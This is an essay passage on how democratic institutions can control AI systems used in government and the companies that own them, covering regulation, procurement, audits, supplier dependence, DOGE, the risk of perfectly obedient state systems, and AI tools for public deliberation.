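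Researchers would have to report corrections and new mistakes separately for each group of claimants, and record how much each mistake harmed the person. They could also plant a few errors, such as a made-up missed appointment in a language model's summary, and stop any resulting letter before it went out. This would directly measure whether officials notice the errors they are supposed to catch.

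The case for reviewing each decision would be much stronger if officials who used the software did clearly better than the software alone, under an ordinary workload and without treating some groups worse. If they did no better, the agency could stop checking every file and move those officials to appeals, where claimants bring evidence the software never had.

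## Can democratic institutions control the systems and their owners?

A caseworker who reviews housing scores can correct only individual files. The city can change what counts as need in the score, or stop using it, only if it controls its own housing department and has some control over the company that supplies the software. Legislation, contracts, audits, public ownership and the power to withdraw a system can each give the city part of that control over the company.

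### The means of control

Legislation binds every supplier in a market. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required the makers of general-purpose models to document how they train them, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, requiring companies to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission cannot choose what a model is for, so a supplier could document its model fully and still sell the city a system whose definition of need excludes the woman on the sofa.

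A public buyer can ask for more than the law requires, because a supplier that wants the contract has to accept the buyer's terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write contracts that protect their data and let them change suppliers. In December it told them to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Contract terms can therefore cover a model's values, though the administration decided what would count as neutral. A single city has much less bargaining power, so many American public bodies share standard terms through the GovAI Coalition, which San José founded in 2023.

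Independent auditors can find faults that a supplier has missed or hidden, if companies give them access. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers largely decided for themselves whether the law applied to them. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law.

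A government can also build or own a system. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. A city can run it on its own machines, where no supplier can alter it. But Apertus is less capable than the leading commercial models, and public ownership does not protect people from misuse by the government itself. The Australian government ran Robodebt, which wrongly accused many people of owing welfare debts.

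All these means of control are weaker if the government cannot stop using a system. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses, and gave departments that relied on them six months to do so. A housing office whose staff no longer know how to rank applicants by hand might need longer.

### The Collingridge dilemma and dependence on suppliers

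In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time people understood what traffic would do to towns, the towns had grown up around cars.

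The AI Act illustrates the first half of the dilemma. The Commission's 2021 draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add most of the rules that the Commission now enforces.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover early and correct easily, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A city that followed his advice might use the housing score in one district, keep caseworkers' rankings in another, and sign only a three-year contract. Running two methods costs money and delays any benefit for half the city, but it lets caseworkers keep the skills the city would need if it decided to go back.

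The longer a government depends on a supplier, the harder and more expensive it becomes to correct a system. After ten years, the caseworkers who once ranked housing applicants may have retired, the records may be in the supplier's format, and the benefits office may have built its own software around the system's scores. The supplier can then raise its price. If it hosts a language model for the city, it can also replace the version the city tested with one that ranks the same households differently. The council still has the legal right to leave, but doing so could stop housing allocations for months.

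Governments sometimes switch software vendors. In 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in about six months. But email is easier to replace because it follows common standards and several products do the same job. Housing scores have no such standard, so a city has to demand usable copies of its data and its scoring rules before it signs the contract.

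### Who chooses the objectives

The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) that the choice of objectives is common to all the problems of AI. He sets out the premises in an earlier paper, *The Political Economy of AI* (2024). AI systems maximise a single measurable objective, but people have different objectives, so every system creates winners and losers. Judging a system for society as a whole means weighing gains to some people against losses to others. Kasy concludes that the public should control the algorithms and data democratically.

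Kasy thinks critics pay too much attention to systems that fail at their task. One of his examples in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) is software that screens out job applicants who might join a union. A more accurate version would serve the employer better and the applicants worse. The employer and the applicants disagree about the objective. According to Kasy, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses that objective in practice.

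He uses scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its prediction error, to explain why so few companies control these inputs. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this formula in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average prediction error, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Halving the second term takes nearly 8 times as many adjustable values, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. The computation needed grows roughly with *N* × *D*, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation. Companies that wanted to lead therefore spent enormous sums, and Kasy thinks this made it impossible for non-commercial groups to compete.

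Owners' objectives shape a model most openly when developers train it on people's ratings of its answers. Kasy cites Grok, the chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, which he says came to regularly produce far-right and antisemitic posts. He also doubts that individual privacy rights can deal with such power. If someone refuses to share her records, a model can still learn from people like her and apply what it learns to her.

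Kasy's argument fits some systems better than others. A housing score with three weights needs little computing power, and a council can set its objective quickly. The scaling law also helps latecomers in one respect, because each further improvement takes the leader more computing power than the last. Several companies now publish capable models that anyone can download, and a city can give such a model its own definition of need. The owners have most control when a public body uses a model they host and lets the model's training determine how need is defined.

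In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Gina Neff (2025) argues that AI as companies now build it concentrates power and puts efficiency ahead of accountability. She reports that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity, and traces their dominance to the early commercial internet. Amazon first sold books, then rented computing services to other firms, which made it hard to do business online without paying Amazon. Cloud companies do not usually decide what their customers' software is for, so their market share does not directly measure their control over objectives. But they can raise prices or refuse service, and a government that rents all its computing power from two firms has few ways to resist.

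The historian Jill Lepore, author of *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), is concerned with control over politics itself. In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, she used "artificial state" for the digital infrastructure that political strategists and companies use to organise and automate political discussion. Her earlier work traced this ambition to the Simulmatics Corporation, which sorted American voters into 480 types and simulated their reactions for John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970, and its advice probably made little difference to Kennedy. Today's platforms have far more data and also carry the discussion they measure. This complicates any plan to control AI companies through elections, because voters learn about those companies partly from services the companies run.

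### Slow, captured or inexpert

Defenders of private control can reply that governments would do worse, and the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States supports part of that reply. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the system of the early 2000s considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether it was fair to older patients and urgent cases. Patients, doctors and advocates debated it through several rounds of public consultation, which produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables and that both medical staff and patient groups praised. The public can therefore revise the weights in an algorithm that decides who gets a kidney, but the paper reports that the process took 20 years, which was too long for patients who needed a kidney when it began.

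Companies can also capture public control. Neff describes how, around the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, firms presented themselves as the only real experts and argued that governments could never manage the dangers. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, blame lobbying and a view of citizens as isolated consumers who protect themselves by giving or refusing consent. They propose an openly anti-capitalist policy with democratic control of infrastructure. But ministers and officials have interests too, and a state-owned AI company could lobby the government from inside.

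Officials can control AI systems without being experts in them. Legislators regulate aircraft and medicines without being engineers or chemists, because they pay specialists who work for the public. Governments need to hire specialists in AI too, and they have to compete with companies that offer much higher salaries. A company's engineers know far more than a council about training a model, but they are no better qualified to decide whether waiting time should count for 60%.

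Private control is faster than democratic control, and speed matters most when a system is doing harm. To respond quickly, a government can give one official the power to suspend a system within hours and leave changes to the system's objectives to a slower public process. Australia could have stopped Robodebt in 2016 with the suspension power alone.

### The perfectly obedient tool

Even if a government overcomes all these obstacles and its systems follow its instructions exactly, as the tool view seems to ask, this creates a new danger. In 1972 John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of the president's political opponents and asked for investigations. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in his safe. If software had chosen whom to investigate and had followed White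 House instructions, the investigations would have begun.

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay, resign or tell a newspaper. A computer system that carries out every order removes that check on their power. This objection is harder to answer than complaints about bad software, because it gets stronger as the software improves.

Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025, with Elon Musk as its leading figure. According to Tech Policy Press' *DOGE and the United States of AI*, it gutted agencies and tried to install AI systems that would identify waste and help shrink the workforce. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted its demands for access to the government's payment system and left his post within days. His refusal alerted the public but did not stop DOGE, and opponents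 soon went to court.

DOGE's tools were often poor. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the opening pages of each contract and valued some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* argues that the same technology could have been put to better use, such as translating public services or speeding up preliminary reviews of disability claims in a system where 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision. This is a good answer to those who blame the technology alone, but it also supports the objection that whether people gain or lose depends on who gives the orders.

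In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Henry Farrell asks whom the government should respond to. He thinks DOGE assumed that officials should respond mainly, perhaps exclusively, to the people at the top, so it saw AI as a way to overcome inertia and disloyalty. Other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public and to revise their goals as they learn about a problem. Both groups complain about slow bureaucracy and might buy the same software, but DOGE would use it to make a benefits office carry out the president's programme, while the other reformers would use it to let a caseworker fix an obvious mistake without consulting several departments.

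Defenders of strong leadership can reply that voters elected the president, not the officials. Officials have also refused orders for bad reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, many officials in the American South obstructed court orders to desegregate schools, and Black children would have been better off with obedient administrators. So although refusal by officials is a check on abuse, it cannot be the main source of democratic control. It matters most when an order is illegal or when a leader is using the state to escape the next election.

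One response is to build systems that refuse certain uses. Before Trump's order of February 2026, Anthropic had declined to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. Some people who fear a state whose systems obey every order will welcome such a refusal, but nobody elected Anthropic, and another supplier may agree to those uses. A legislature could instead write the limits into law, so that neither a minister nor a company decides alone what the system will refuse.

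Another response is to divide control. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes that different branches of government use AI systems to check one another, so that a court's system might examine whether an executive agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. This would help if the court chose and controlled its own system, but much less if both branches rented the same company's model or if the executive could cut off the court's access.

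These responses change what it means for a system to be a tool of the public. A tax system, for example, has to reject illegal commands, because otherwise it is the tool of whoever holds office. Someone outside the chain of command also has to see that such commands were given. Officials should keep making the decisions where the ability to refuse matters most, such as whether to sign an arrest warrant or stop a family's only income. The duty of human review has a different purpose, which is to catch the machine's errors.

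### AI tools for public deliberation

Public control also requires a way to find out what the public wants. The best-known experiment with AI for this purpose is two years old and used a 2022 language model. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. In groups of about five, participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The participants voted, criticised the winner and voted again on revised versions.

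The researchers measured the machine's narrow lead over human mediators in 75 groups. They paid one member of each group to mediate, with a bonus for statements the group preferred. These mediators were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism.

The researchers used other groups to test whether opinions moved. They measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so an 80% to 20% split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points after people used the machine, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests the mediation may matter more than the AI.

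Another 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, used the system in three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts from a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side of a vote to accept the result as legitimate. The researchers randomly assigned 181 Americans to four groups. One group talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and political views. Another used an interactive chart that placed other participants according to their predicted support for a proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences. A third group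 did the interview and then used the chart, and the fourth did neither.

Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers staged the results so that everyone lost, and they selected the profiles in the chart to make the majority appear to be on the other side. Among people who had not done the interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above roughly three-quarters of those who had neither tool. Understanding of the decision rose by 0.77 and willingness to comply by 0.34, though the evidence for the effect on compliance was weaker (*p* = 0.06). Support for the policies themselves did not change. People who had done the interview felt more heard, but the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these participants had put more into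 the process and so took losing harder.

The finding is encouraging because voters who understand their opponents are more likely to keep a democracy together. It is also a warning, because participants came to trust a vote whose outcome the researchers had fixed in advance. One person who saw no chart correctly suspected that the vote was rigged. Another, who saw the chart, wondered whether the percentages were real, but hearing a recording of himself reassured him. A government could use the same tool to win consent to a decision it had already made. The study measured whether people accepted the outcome. Showing that the process was fair would require other evidence, such as a count that outsiders could check.

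Some critics think this approach repeats the mistake of solutionism. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens", because participants never answer one another and an algorithm calculates what they will accept. They argue that such tools treat democracy's problems as technical ones of scale and bias, when people need parties, unions and movements strong enough to fight for their interests. They also object that Google owns the machine, since citizens might want to discuss Google's power. They observed an EU citizens' panel on virtual worlds in which participants received virtual-reality goggles and produced recommendations that Oleart and Palomo Hernández describe as very friendly to business.

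Participants wrote the opinions and criticisms that the machine worked from, so "without citizens" is an exaggeration. Tessler and colleagues also note in the 2024 paper that a group statement can record a disagreement instead of hiding it. But the critics are right that someone chooses the question and the goal. The researchers used a language model to propose the questions, then vetted them. In their later paper, they explain that whoever runs the system can change how it combines the rankings, for instance to give a minority more influence. If the public can see and change that rule, the tool is no more solutionist than a published voting system. It would be solutionist if a ministry used the tool to turn a dispute over rent control into a search for wording that everyone could sign.

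*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take more time than most citizens have. This would let many more people take part in name. But in the study by Fulay and colleagues, hearing why other people disagreed seems to have built trust, and people represented by an AI would miss that experience.

Companies have also run their own consultations. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI, a programme that Moats and Ganguly (2025) review in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. OpenAI said when it announced the programme that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being, so participants could advise the company but not control it.

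### How to tell whether control is real

An owner's cooperation is weak evidence of public control when the owner and the public want the same thing. Suppose a citizens' panel makes 20 recommendations to an AI company and the company adopts 15, or 75%. If the company had already planned to adopt 14 of those, the panel changed its mind on only one of the other six. To measure control, researchers would have to record what the owner intended before the panel met.

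The same principle applies to the other means of control.

| Means | Evidence of control | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A regulator makes a large company change a profitable model | The company publishes a safety policy |
| Procurement | A city changes supplier on time and keeps its data | The contract has an exit clause |
| Audit | An auditor the company did not choose reports a serious fault, and the company fixes it | The company passes its own test |
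| Public ownership | Citizens get a system changed although ministers liked it as it was | The state owns the computers |
| Withdrawal | An office works for a week without the system | The system has an off switch |
| Deliberation | A panel reverses a decision its sponsor wanted | Participants say they trust the process |

A city could test each year whether it can manage without a supplier's scoring system. The housing office would switch off the score for a week without warning and rank new applicants by hand. The council would publish how many families had to wait longer and how much the week cost. If the office could not cope, the council would learn that it could not yet use its right to leave the supplier, and it could hire staff or change the contract before it needed to leave.

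Such a test would not show whether anything restrains the council itself. To test that, an inspector who answers to a court could, with the court's permission, have a senior official send an unlawful order to a secure copy of the system, where it would affect nobody. The order might be to move the council's critics to the bottom of the housing list. The inspector would see whether the system carried out the order, whether any employee objected, and whether a record of it reached someone the council could not dismiss.
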